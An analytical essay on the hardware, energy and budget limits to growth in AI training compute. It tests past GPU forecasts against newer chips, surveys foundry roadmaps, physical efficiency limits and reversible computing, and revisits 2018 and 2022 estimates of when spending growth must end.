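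Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the projection 1,000 times with different limits and trend lines. For the best GPUs, the median date was 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of all growth. Performance levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

The same projection for typical GPUs gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Typical GPUs can't have a higher physical limit than the best ones, and the forecasters trust the lower range more. The discrepancy suggests that the projected ceiling depends a lot on which trend line they extend. They also convert the ceiling into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, which must be a mistake, because a GPU that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for three years does about 10^22 FLOP in total and costs thousands of dollars.

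### Testing the forecast against Blackwell and Rubin

Process size is the forecast's weakest input. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu called it "a made-up term" but used it because it had closely followed the smallest real dimension of a transistor. The sizes in process names now fall much faster than the physical dimensions. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) lists A7, or 0.7 nanometres, as the generation after A10, and continues to A2 in about 2041. The names will therefore pass the lower limit on transistor size while wires are still well over ten nanometres apart. Transistors per square millimetre would have been a better input. It would also have made the forecast more pessimistic, because density has already fallen behind the trend that the model extends to about 2030.

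Two other simplifications have the opposite effect. The model leaves out 3D stacking and assumes that GPUs stay about the same size. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each join two very large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. But the forecasters pointed out that a GPU with twice as much silicon also costs more, so its performance per dollar doesn't necessarily improve.

The most serious problem is that the model counts only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. AI training mostly uses tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in a single step, and it uses shorter number formats.

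| | H100 (2022) | Blackwell, GB200 version (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process family | 5 nm | 5 nm, revised | 3 nm |
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| 32-bit FLOP/s, no tensor cores | 6.7 × 10^13 | 8.0 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s, tensor cores | 1.0 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4.0 × 10^15 |

The forecast has held up rather well on the model's measure of performance. Rubin is already within the range predicted for the ceiling. The model predicted that the best GPUs would double in performance every 2.7 years, but the doubling from the H100 to Rubin took four, so if anything the forecast was too optimistic. Blackwell gained only about 20% on the H100 with 2.6 times as many transistors, because Nvidia had little reason to use them for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

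The plateau Hobbhahn and Besiroglu predicted has been almost no use as a guide to AI training. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 reached the top of their predicted range in 2022, the year of the forecast, and Rubin is four times faster. Tensor-core performance surely has a limit, but they didn't estimate it.

### How much room physics leaves

The blogger Veedrac makes the most detailed optimistic case in *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021). Hobbhahn and Besiroglu summarise it as a further 20- to 100-fold gain in density, but the essay goes well beyond that.

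The twentyfold part comes from ordinary flat chips. Nvidia's GPUs of 2020 had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry planning document, implied about a billion by 2028. After that, the roadmap turned to stacking. Veedrac imagined 100 layers of logic, each 40 micrometres thick, in a block 30 millimetres long, 30 wide and 4 high. The block would hold about 100 trillion transistors. Manufacturers were already selling flash memory with 144 layers, so 100 layers of logic didn't seem absurd. Even then, each transistor would take up about two billion atoms' worth of silicon. If designers could make each transistor as compact in height as in width, they might cut that volume another hundredfold.

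This argument is hard to fault on physics, but it is a much weaker guide to what buyers will be able to afford. Flash memory is easier to stack than logic because it gives off little heat and factories form many of its layers together. A hundred layers of busy logic would push up to 100 times as much heat through the same footprint as one layer. Veedrac proposes cooling channels inside the stack, which might work. But stacking 100 finished dies also takes 100 times as much processed silicon as using one, so it doesn't make each transistor cheaper. Large savings would require a way to build many layers of logic at once, and nobody has one ready for production.

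Veedrac later reviewed the essay in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, and was fairly critical of it. TSMC's 3-nanometre processes had brought only about a 35% gain in density over Apple's 2020 chip, and the slowdown in SRAM had mattered more than expected. The IRDS had delayed its target for lines with a half-spacing of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033. It attributed the delay to better packaging and cleverer layouts, which had made finer lines less urgent. Veedrac leaves open whether that is the real reason or whether progress has plateaued. It was still too early to judge 3D stacking.

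If Rubin's two dies are about as large as Blackwell's, Nvidia has reached roughly 200 million transistors per square millimetre, a fourfold gain compared with the twentyfold gain in the forecast. The process TSMC plans for 2028 would raise that to about 300 million, less than a third of the forecast billion.

### What the chipmakers have planned

Chipmakers usually describe a new process by comparing it with their previous one. The speed and power gains in the table are alternatives, so a designer can run the transistors faster on the same power, use less power at the same speed, or get part of each gain.

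| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Density gain | Speed or power gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | late 2025 | 3 nm | over 1.15× | 15% faster or 30% less power |
| TSMC A16 | 2027 | N2P | 1.07–1.10× | 8–10% faster or 15–20% less power |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.2× | 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power |
| TSMC A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06× | not given |
| Intel 18A | under way | Intel 3 | 1.3× | 18% faster or 38% less power |
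| Intel 14A | 2028 | 18A | 1.3× | up to 35% less power |

The N2 figures are from TSMC's *Transistor Structure*, and those for later TSMC processes are from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). TSMC calculates chip density for a mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, so it rises less than the density of logic alone (1.23× for A14). Together, the N2 and A14 gains increase chip density about 1.4× between 2023 and 2028, or 7% a year, a rate at which it doubles roughly every eleven years. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC expects trial production of A14 in 2027, so the schedule seems to be holding. Power is improving much more than density, and two successive 30% reductions would halve the energy that each switch uses.

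Intel gives figures for 18A, which is in high-volume production in the United States, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 14A performance and new 'Turbo Cells'* (2025) has Intel's figures for 14A. Intel has reportedly brought 14A forward from 2029 to 2028, though this depends on yields and on customers signing up, according to Digital Citizen's *Intel Moves 14A High Volume Production Forward to 2028*. Samsung missed its original 2027 target for mass production of its 1.4-nanometre process and now aims to start in 2029, Financial News (2026) reported. TweakTown's *Samsung to begin mass production of its cutting-edge 1.4nm process in 2029* (2026) attributes the delay to Samsung's decision to concentrate on its 2-nanometre yields.

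Several of these gains don't come from smaller transistors. In A16, TSMC moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signals. This most helps large chips that draw a lot of power. IT之家 reports that Nvidia will use A16 for Feynman, the GPU generation after Rubin. A12, due in 2029, makes the same change to A14. TSMC says A12 will be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, a current 3-nanometre process.

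High-NA lithography could let chipmakers print finer lines, but TSMC doesn't plan to use it for any process through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told Tom's Hardware that the company kept finding ways to scale without the "very, very expensive" machines. Intel plans to use them for its 14A process. According to *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*, a forum summary by benb, imec's roadmap puts the finest wires 22 nanometres apart, then 21, then 18 at A10, which is below the 20-nanometre limit of the standard machines. This suggests that TSMC will eventually need either high-NA lithography or more multi-pass printing.

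imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* projects that nanosheet transistors will be used until A10 and that complementary FETs, or CFETs, will replace them from A7. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) reports that the spacing between gates is close to its practical minimum, so further gains in density have to come from other changes. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which normally sit side by side, and a CFET stacks one on top of the other.

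*Moore's Law, past and future* estimates that this would roughly double transistor density. However, Farokhnejad, Van de Put and Hellings (2025) simulated CFET designs and found that those at A7 needed a reduction in unwanted electrical capacitance just to match the performance of N2. A generation of chips in the early 2030s might therefore fit twice as many transistors into the same area without those transistors being any faster.

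### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

For training compute, a transistor's cost matters more than its size. Constantin reproduces estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28-nanometre node, and then rose. By the 3-nanometre generation, it had returned to about its 2005 level. More recent evidence is thin, but it also suggests that transistors are no longer getting cheaper. IT之家 reports that the price of a finished wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, could rise by up to 20% in 2027. A14 is 1.2 times as dense as N2, so if an A14 wafer costs 20% more than an N2 wafer, the cost per transistor stays the same.

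Buyers of AI chips have done somewhat better than this. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 and has nearly 14 times as many transistors (208 billion against 15.3 billion). After inflation, the price per transistor has fallen by about 60% in nine years, or only about 10% a year. The two prices include memory and Nvidia's profit margin, so they don't measure what the transistors cost to make.

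The same two chips show roughly where the performance came from. Of the GB300's 200-fold advantage, a factor of about 2.6 came from a larger area of silicon and about 5.2 from fitting more transistors into each square millimetre. The remaining factor of nearly 15 came from getting more work out of each transistor, mainly through tensor cores and shorter number formats. On a logarithmic scale, design and number formats supplied about half of the gain, density about 30% and larger chips the rest. *Moore's Law, past and future* similarly attributes much of the H100's improvement to better ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic.

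Since the H100, shrinking transistors has contributed even less. The biggest recent jump in price-performance in Epoch AI's data, a doubling, came with Blackwell, which TSMC makes on a revised version of the H100's process rather than a new generation. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 because it uses two dies instead of one and each die holds 1.3 times as many.

Chip packages will keep getting bigger. TSMC measures them in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a standard machine can print at once, about 850 square millimetres. TSMC (2026) says it now makes 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle one for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory. It also plans to stack one A14 die on another from 2029. Dates for the most ambitious designs have been slipping. TSMC (2025) scheduled SoW-X, a system the size of a whole wafer, for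 2027, but a year later it expected a 40-reticle version in 2029. Large packages let dies exchange data quickly and with less energy, which can raise utilisation, but they don't reduce the cost of each square millimetre of silicon.

Number formats can't keep getting shorter, because Nvidia already advertises 4-bit arithmetic and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Training at such low precision may not work well. Tensor cores were a big one-time improvement. Designers may well find something comparable, but the 49% yearly improvement in price-performance comes largely from gains like these, which are less dependable than transistor shrinking was in its best decades.

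### What would happen if price-performance froze

Suppose that the largest training run costs $1 billion and that nobody will ever pay more than $100 billion for one. At the recent growth rate of 3.5× a year, spending gets there in

ln 100 ÷ ln 3.5 = 3.7 years

Now suppose that chips stop improving today. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, developers must increase spending fivefold a year, and they reach $100 billion in

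ln 100 ÷ ln 5 = 2.9 years

If price-performance stopped improving altogether, which nobody expects, the trend would end only about ten months sooner. If it improved by 20% a year instead of 49%, spending would have to grow about 4.2-fold a year to sustain the trend and would reach the cap after 3.2 years. As long as budgets can grow this fast, the end of transistor shrinking makes little difference to when the trend ends.

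Chip improvement makes more difference to how much compute developers have by then. If price-performance improves about 4.3-fold over the 3.7 years, the $100 billion run uses about 430 times as much compute as the original run. If chips stop improving, it uses 100 times as much.

Once spending stops growing, nearly all further growth in compute comes from better price-performance. If only transistor density keeps improving, at 7% a year, and wafer prices stay the same, compute grows by about 40% in five years, compared with sevenfold at the recent rate. If transistors also switch faster, by the 15% per generation that TSMC advertises for N2 and A14, the five-year gain rises to about 80%.

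## How much energy a calculation must use

Faster transistors are useful only if a chip can get rid of the heat they give off. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts through about 8 square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much per square centimetre as an electric hotplate. The building has a limit as well, because a data centre can draw only as much power as its grid connection and generators supply. Once a developer is using all of it,

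computing speed (FLOP/s) = power (watts) × energy efficiency (FLOP per joule)

and the machines in that building can get faster only by doing more FLOP with each joule. Transistors that are smaller or cheaper but no more efficient don't help.

An H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at its 16-bit peak. Colossus as a whole does about half that, 6.7 × 10^11, because its 300 megawatts also power servers, network switches and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of the power in AI data centres at about 40%.

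### The least energy that one bit needs

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The reason is that erasure sends two possible states, 0 and 1, to the same final state. The bit becomes more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to become more disorderly by at least as much, which they do by warming up. Ordinary logic discards information constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

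A working chip needs more than this minimum because random thermal motion can flip a bit. If the energy holding a bit in place is n times Landauer's minimum, the chance of a flip is very roughly 1 in 2^n at each opportunity. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each with a billion opportunities a second, would need an n of about 66 to average one error a second and about 91 to average one a year.

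In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) similarly assume that reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. The bottom of that range looks optimistic, since at ten times the minimum about one in a thousand opportunities for an error would produce one. Switching a logic gate in today's chips uses at least 10^-16 joules, some 35,000 times the minimum.

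### Switches, wires and leaks

Ho and colleagues studied how efficient CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, could ever become. They examined its three main energy losses, which come from switching transistors, charging wires and leakage.

For switching alone,

FLOP per joule = 1 ÷ (energy per switch × switches per FLOP)

They counted switches for 4-bit numbers, the shortest format that seemed plausible for training. A 4-bit multiplier needs roughly 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch at once, so the lowest possible count is about 30 switches per FLOP. Their highest count, 3,000, allows for ten times as many transistors, to include control circuits, and assumes that all of them switch. The tenfold allowance for control circuits seems realistic, because the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third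 of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

Wires lose energy because sending a signal means filling the wire with charge and later draining it. For a full cycle of charging and draining, the loss per FLOP is

capacitance per metre × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire stores per volt. Smaller transistors store less charge, but a given length of wire still stores about as much, because its capacitance depends on the wire's proportions and insulation rather than its size. Wire capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Making wires thinner without moving them closer together reduces capacitance somewhat but raises resistance by more, which slows the signals. Better insulation could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the best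 insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing.

When transistors shrink, the wires between neighbouring transistors get shorter, but wires that cross the whole chip get shorter only if the chip does too. Sending data over these longer distances takes more energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending one bit across a chip uses 0.6, and fetching one bit from the main memory uses about 5. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per FLOP overall, which suggests that only around a fifth of its energy goes into arithmetic.

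Lowering the voltage could save the most energy because the loss depends on the voltage squared. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy 49-fold. In theory, transistors can switch at 0.036 volts. But at that voltage a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the lower voltage saved.

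Leakage is the other obstacle to lowering the voltage. Circuits run slower at lower voltages and so leak for longer during each operation. Below about 0.2 volts, the total energy per operation can start to rise again. At ordinary voltages, leakage matters less than engineers once feared. Eighty billion of the older flat transistors could leak 520 watts, most of an H100's power, but the same number of FinFETs can leak only about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore left leakage out of their final sum.

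| Quantity | Chips around 2023 | Range assumed at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10^-16 joules or more | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit FLOP | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 picofarads per cm | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm |
| Wire length per transistor | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

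At the middle of these ranges, switches and wires use about the same amount of energy. The optimistic end of the wire estimate isn't physically realistic, because it implies 2.5 × 10^-21 joules per wire, slightly less than Landauer's minimum. Thermal noise would drown out such a weak signal. The model also counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out the long connections to memory. Both choices make the limit look higher than a real training chip could reach.

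### Two hundred times better, at 16 bits

Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges many times and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the true limit has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16.

Their best-known result, that chips can become about 200 times more efficient, compares efficiency at 16 bits. Multiplying numbers that are four times as long takes about 16 times as much work, so they divided the 4-bit limit by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Comparing the 4-bit limit directly with the H100's 16-bit efficiency would give a meaningless ratio of more than 3,000, because the two figures measure different amounts of work per operation.

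Energy efficiency may have more room to improve with shorter number formats. In theory, halving the length of the numbers cuts the energy per calculation to a quarter, but an H100 only doubles its speed when it goes from 16 bits to 8. The same method therefore gives a gap of about 400-fold at 8 bits, and about 800-fold at 4 bits if the chip's speed doubled again. To close this wider gap, designers would have to cut the energy that chips use for everything except arithmetic, which has proved the hardest part to reduce.

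### How long the gains would last

The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.34× a year between 2019 and 2025, as Pilz and colleagues measured at 16 bits, almost entirely because of new chips. At that rate, a 207-fold gain takes

ln 207 ÷ ln 1.34 = 18 years

At 32 bits, graphics processors have historically doubled their efficiency every 2.7 years. At this slightly slower rate, they would reach the limit 21 years after 2023, in about 2044 rather than 2041. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a faster rate for the chips alone, which would bring the date forward to 2039. If the estimate of the limit is off by a factor of five, the date moves by only five and a half years in either direction.

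It isn't clear that efficiency will keep improving by 34% a year. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's newest experimental chip is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one IBM showed in 2021, or about 11% a year. The power savings that TSMC advertises for its next two full generations come to about 14% a year. Designers would have to find the rest of the 34% elsewhere. If efficiency improved by only 14% a year, chips would take about 40 years to make the 207-fold gain and reach the limit, but only because they were improving more slowly.

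For training compute, the yearly rate matters much more than the final limit. The table assumes that the largest run used all 300 megawatts of Colossus in early 2025, that compute grows fivefold a year, and that run length, number format and utilisation stay the same.

| Year | Training compute (2025 = 1) | Power if efficiency rises 1.34× a year | Power if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
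| 2025 | 1 | 0.3 GW | 0.3 GW |
| 2026 | 5 | 1.1 GW | 1.2 GW |
| 2027 | 25 | 4.2 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 2028 | 125 | 16 GW | 17 GW |
| 2029 | 625 | 58 GW | 67 GW |
| 2030 | 3,125 | 220 GW | 260 GW |

The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. On this path, a single training run would need more than that by 2029.

Power rises about 3.7-fold a year in the middle column, but the actual power needed for the largest runs has only about doubled each year. Longer runs and shorter number formats explain most of the difference, since both add FLOP without adding much to the power a site draws. But there is little room left to lengthen runs or shorten number formats.

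Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single data centre has grown 2.3× a year, doubling every ten months. Combined with a 1.34× yearly gain in computing speed per watt, this would let the computing speed of the largest site grow about 3.1× a year, still well short of fivefold. If a developer couldn't get any more power, its computing speed would grow only 1.34× a year, or about 4.3-fold in five years, less than the sevenfold growth that a fixed budget would allow if price-performance kept improving at its recent rate.

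Even if engineers achieved the whole 207-fold gain tomorrow, it would sustain fivefold annual growth on a fixed power supply for only 3.3 years. Slow progress towards the physical limit on conventional chips could end the current trend, but the limit itself is too far away to do so.

The cost of electricity is a smaller problem than its supply. Colossus draws about 1,500 watts per chip. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $6,600 over five years, compared with about $35,000 for the hardware.

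### Computing without erasing

Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to chips that turn the energy of each signal into heat. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information but not for calculating, so a computer that never erased anything would have no known minimum. Charles Bennett described how such a computer could work in 1973, according to the science and technology magazine Works in Progress. The computer completes the calculation, copies the answer and then runs every step backwards to return to its starting state.

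Reversible chips combine this kind of logic with adiabatic switching, which raises and lowers voltages gradually. A conventional circuit connects an empty wire to the full voltage at once, and the rush of current heats the wire. If the voltage rises slowly instead, the energy lost is roughly

(R × C ÷ t) × C × V²

where R is the circuit's resistance, C its capacitance, V the voltage and t the time the voltage takes to rise. Doubling t halves the loss. The circuit then returns most of the charge to a resonator, which stores the energy for the next operation, much as a pendulum does between swings.

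The logic has to be reversible so that the charge has a path back. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, notes that this path exists only if the circuit un-computes its result. Reversible circuits also need extra signal lines and produce leftover outputs, so running the larger circuit uses some of the energy they recover.

The most advanced attempt comes from Vaire Computing, a London start-up. Before its first test chip arrived, the company expected, based on simulations, to recycle 50% of the energy (Clarke, *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). In May 2025 Vaire said its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, including AI (Kahn, 2025, Fortune). In tests that August, the chip used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation (Science News,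 *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*).

Vaire's chip is an achievement because it was the first to combine reversible logic with a resonator on the same piece of silicon. But its 30% energy saving equals only about 15 months of normal improvement in efficiency. The chip also contained little more than simple adders and shift registers, made on an old 22-nanometre process. Vaire states on its website a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years", but no measurements so far come close to supporting this.

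Slowness matters less for AI than for most computing, because AI work divides well among many chips. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, told the science website FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Two half-speed chips could then do the work of one full-speed chip on half the power. But if a reversible chip cost as much as an H100 in Colossus and drew the same power at full speed, the second chip would cost $35,000 and save $3,300 of electricity at today's prices. A developer would make that trade only if it could buy more chips but not more power.

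DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis blames the inductor, the coil that usually stores the recycled energy, because it loses too much energy on each cycle. A reversible chip's circuits need about as much power as a conventional chip's, even though they return most of it, so the inductors for a large AI chip would have to handle a kilowatt or more.

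The proposed solution is a thin superconducting inductor that stores much more energy in the same area. By DeBenedictis's design calculations, one layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, would need hundreds. Nobody has built a chip to this design. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, reversible computing will "soon be the only remaining way forward" for general digital computing. "Soon" seems much too early, because perhaps a 200-fold gain is still available to conventional chips.

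### Colder chips, light and analogue circuits

Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, so cooling a computer seems to reduce the energy it must use. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, stored a bit in a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, which could rest in either of two places. At 4.2 kelvin, they measured the work needed to push the vortex back and forth and found values as low as four times Landauer's minimum. They inferred the energy needed to erase the bit from simulations, and Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, gives this as about five times the minimum.

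Refrigeration cancels most of the energy saving. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. With that work included, the measured bit uses about 10^-20 joules, four times the minimum at room temperature. Real refrigerators need considerably more work. The bit still uses thousands of times less energy than today's logic gates, but the experiment moved only a single bit, at most 150,000 times a second, while an H100's clock ticks 1.8 billion times a second.

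Cooling with liquid nitrogen is a less extreme option. According to DeBenedictis, a US defence research programme aims to improve the performance per watt of conventional circuits 25-fold by running them at 77 kelvin. If that target excludes the energy used for cooling, the gain would fall to about sixfold even with a perfect refrigerator.

Optical links can reduce the energy needed to move data over longer distances. A longer electrical wire takes more charge, whereas light can travel much further along a fibre with little extra energy. Data centres already use fibre for their longer connections, and engineers want to bring it closer to the chip, where sending one bit off the chip electrically takes 1 to 10 picojoules. However, optical links don't reduce the energy used by the arithmetic or the short wires around it. If GPUs use 40% of a data centre's power, even eliminating all the power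 used outside them would make the whole site only 2.5 times as efficient, equal to about three years of the current trend. Optics could gain more than that only by also reducing the energy used by the GPUs' own connections to memory.

In-memory computing does the arithmetic where the numbers are stored, to avoid moving them. Many designs are analogue. They represent numbers as voltages or charges and add them by letting the charges combine on a shared wire, so one step can replace hundreds of digital additions. Designers have reported measuring between 177 trillion and about 1,200 trillion operations per joule in such circuits, compared with 2.8 trillion for an H100 at 8 bits. But the highest figures tend to come from small, specialised circuits working with numbers only a few bits long, and a complete training chip would also use energy to move data between thousands of such circuits.

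Training is particularly hard to do with analogue memory. Noise limits how precisely a voltage can represent a number, and converting the results back to digital form takes energy. Unlike answering questions, training also changes the model's stored numbers at every step, so the chip has to keep rewriting its memory with corrections that may be smaller than the noise.

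## Estimates from 2018 and 2022 of how long the growth could be paid for

Conventional chips may improve for two more decades before they reach a physical limit, but budgets are a nearer limit. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising several-fold a year while economies grow by a few per cent, so at some point nobody will be able to pay for the next run. That date can be calculated from an assumed growth rate, starting cost and maximum cost. Researchers published three such estimates in 2018 and 2022, and enough time has passed to check them.

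### Carey's calculation

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford the growth rate that OpenAI had published two months earlier. OpenAI originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Growing tenfold takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 doublings, so compute was growing tenfold every 11.6 months, or 0.97 years.

Computing was also getting cheaper. According to AI Impacts, its price had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century, but only every 10 to 16 years more recently. Carey used 4 and 12 years as the range. Falling prices make the cost of a run grow a little more slowly than its compute. If both rates are in factors of ten per year, one subtracts from the other:

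1 ÷ T = 1 ÷ 0.97 − 1 ÷ P

Here T is the number of years the cost of the largest run takes to grow tenfold, and P is the number of years the price of computing takes to fall tenfold. T is 1.05 years if P is 12, and 1.28 years if P is 4. Carey published figures of 1.1 and 1.4 years after mistakenly subtracting 1 ÷ P from 0.97 instead of from 1 ÷ 0.97. The error overstates by a few months how long the trend stays affordable.

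The estimate started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and the experiments that led up to it. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had put the hardware at up to $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. At the public rental price of Google's chips, the final run would also have cost about $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, which gives roughly $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole experiment.

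The remaining input is the most anyone would pay. The richest potential funder was probably the US government, which by Carey's figures had spent 1% of GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5% on NASA during the Apollo programme. When Carey wrote, 1% of GDP was about $200 billion. For a company, the limit was $20 billion, roughly what Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion) each spent on all research and development in a year.

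The time it takes to reach a ceiling is

T × log₁₀(ceiling ÷ starting cost)

| | Logarithm | Carey's result | With the slip corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's $20 billion | log₁₀ 2,000 = 3.30 | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| The US government's $200 billion | log₁₀ 20,000 = 4.30 | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| Extra time if new hardware is 1,000 times cheaper | log₁₀ 1,000 = 3 | 3.4–4.2 years | 3.2–3.8 years |

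Overall, Carey estimated that the growth could continue for 3.5 to 10 years. The long end assumes a government budget, quickly falling prices and a further thousandfold saving from specialised chips. For the trend to last much beyond a decade, the economy would have to grow about tenfold a year. These estimates are upper bounds, since the growth might stop sooner for other reasons, such as AI research proving less useful than investors hoped.

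Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had recently told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five years using only proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction. On these figures, companies would have dropped out by the end of those five years, and the government could have continued for at most one more year.

### Why the ceiling matters so little

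The formula uses the logarithm of the spending ceiling, so a government willing to pay ten times as much, $2 trillion for one training run, would extend the trend by only one more T, a little over a year. The starting cost matters just as little. If AlphaGo Zero cost $3 million instead of $10 million, the trend could continue for another seven or eight months.

The growth rate, by contrast, greatly changes the estimate. The table uses the corrected formula and assumes that the price of computing falls tenfold every 12 years.

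| Compute doubles every | Years to $20 billion | Years to $200 billion | Years to $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 5.2 months | 5.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 6 months | 6.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 13.5 | 16.7 |

If compute doubled every 6 months instead of every 3.5 months, the largest training run would reach a cost of $200 billion 3.8 years later. If compute kept doubling every 3.5 months, the government would need more than 3,000 times as much money to extend the growth by the same 3.8 years.

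The price of computing is somewhere in between. When compute doubles every 3.5 months, changing P from 12 years to 4 delays the $200 billion run by about a year. When compute doubles every 6 months, the same change delays it by almost four years, because falling prices then offset more of the growth.

The growth rate was the most important input, but it was unreliable because OpenAI's series was short and ended with an outlier, AlphaGo Zero.

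### When a run would cost as much as US GDP

Three and a half years later, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Their paper, *AI and Compute*, has the same title as OpenAI's 2018 post and uses OpenAI's corrected doubling time of 3.4 months.

Lohn and Musser took their prices from Google's cloud service. At the advertised peak speed of Google's TPU v3 chip, a petaflop/s-day of training took about 57 hours and cost about $450. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which comes to $1.65 million at that price. They assumed 100% utilisation to keep their estimates low and avoid exaggerating the problem, and thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the actual cost.

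By the end of 2021, their trend line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days for one model. They extended it from there, holding prices constant.

| Date on the trend line | Cost of the largest run | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
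| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme |
| June 2026 | over $20 trillion | US GDP |

Cheaper computing does little to delay the date when the cost passes US GDP. If price-performance doubles every four years, the date moves from June to November 2026. If it doubles every two years, the date moves to May 2027. Even if it doubled every year, the cost would pass GDP before the end of the decade.

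Lohn and Musser were rather pessimistic about chip prices. Nvidia's A100 offered only about 5% more FLOP per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic than the V100 of 2017. They knew that shorter number formats had made Nvidia's newest chips two to three times faster for training, but expected those gains to run out soon. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's forecast of GPU performance, from the same year, had a similar weakness. The weakness matters much less in Lohn and Musser's estimate, because their dates depend so little on chip prices.

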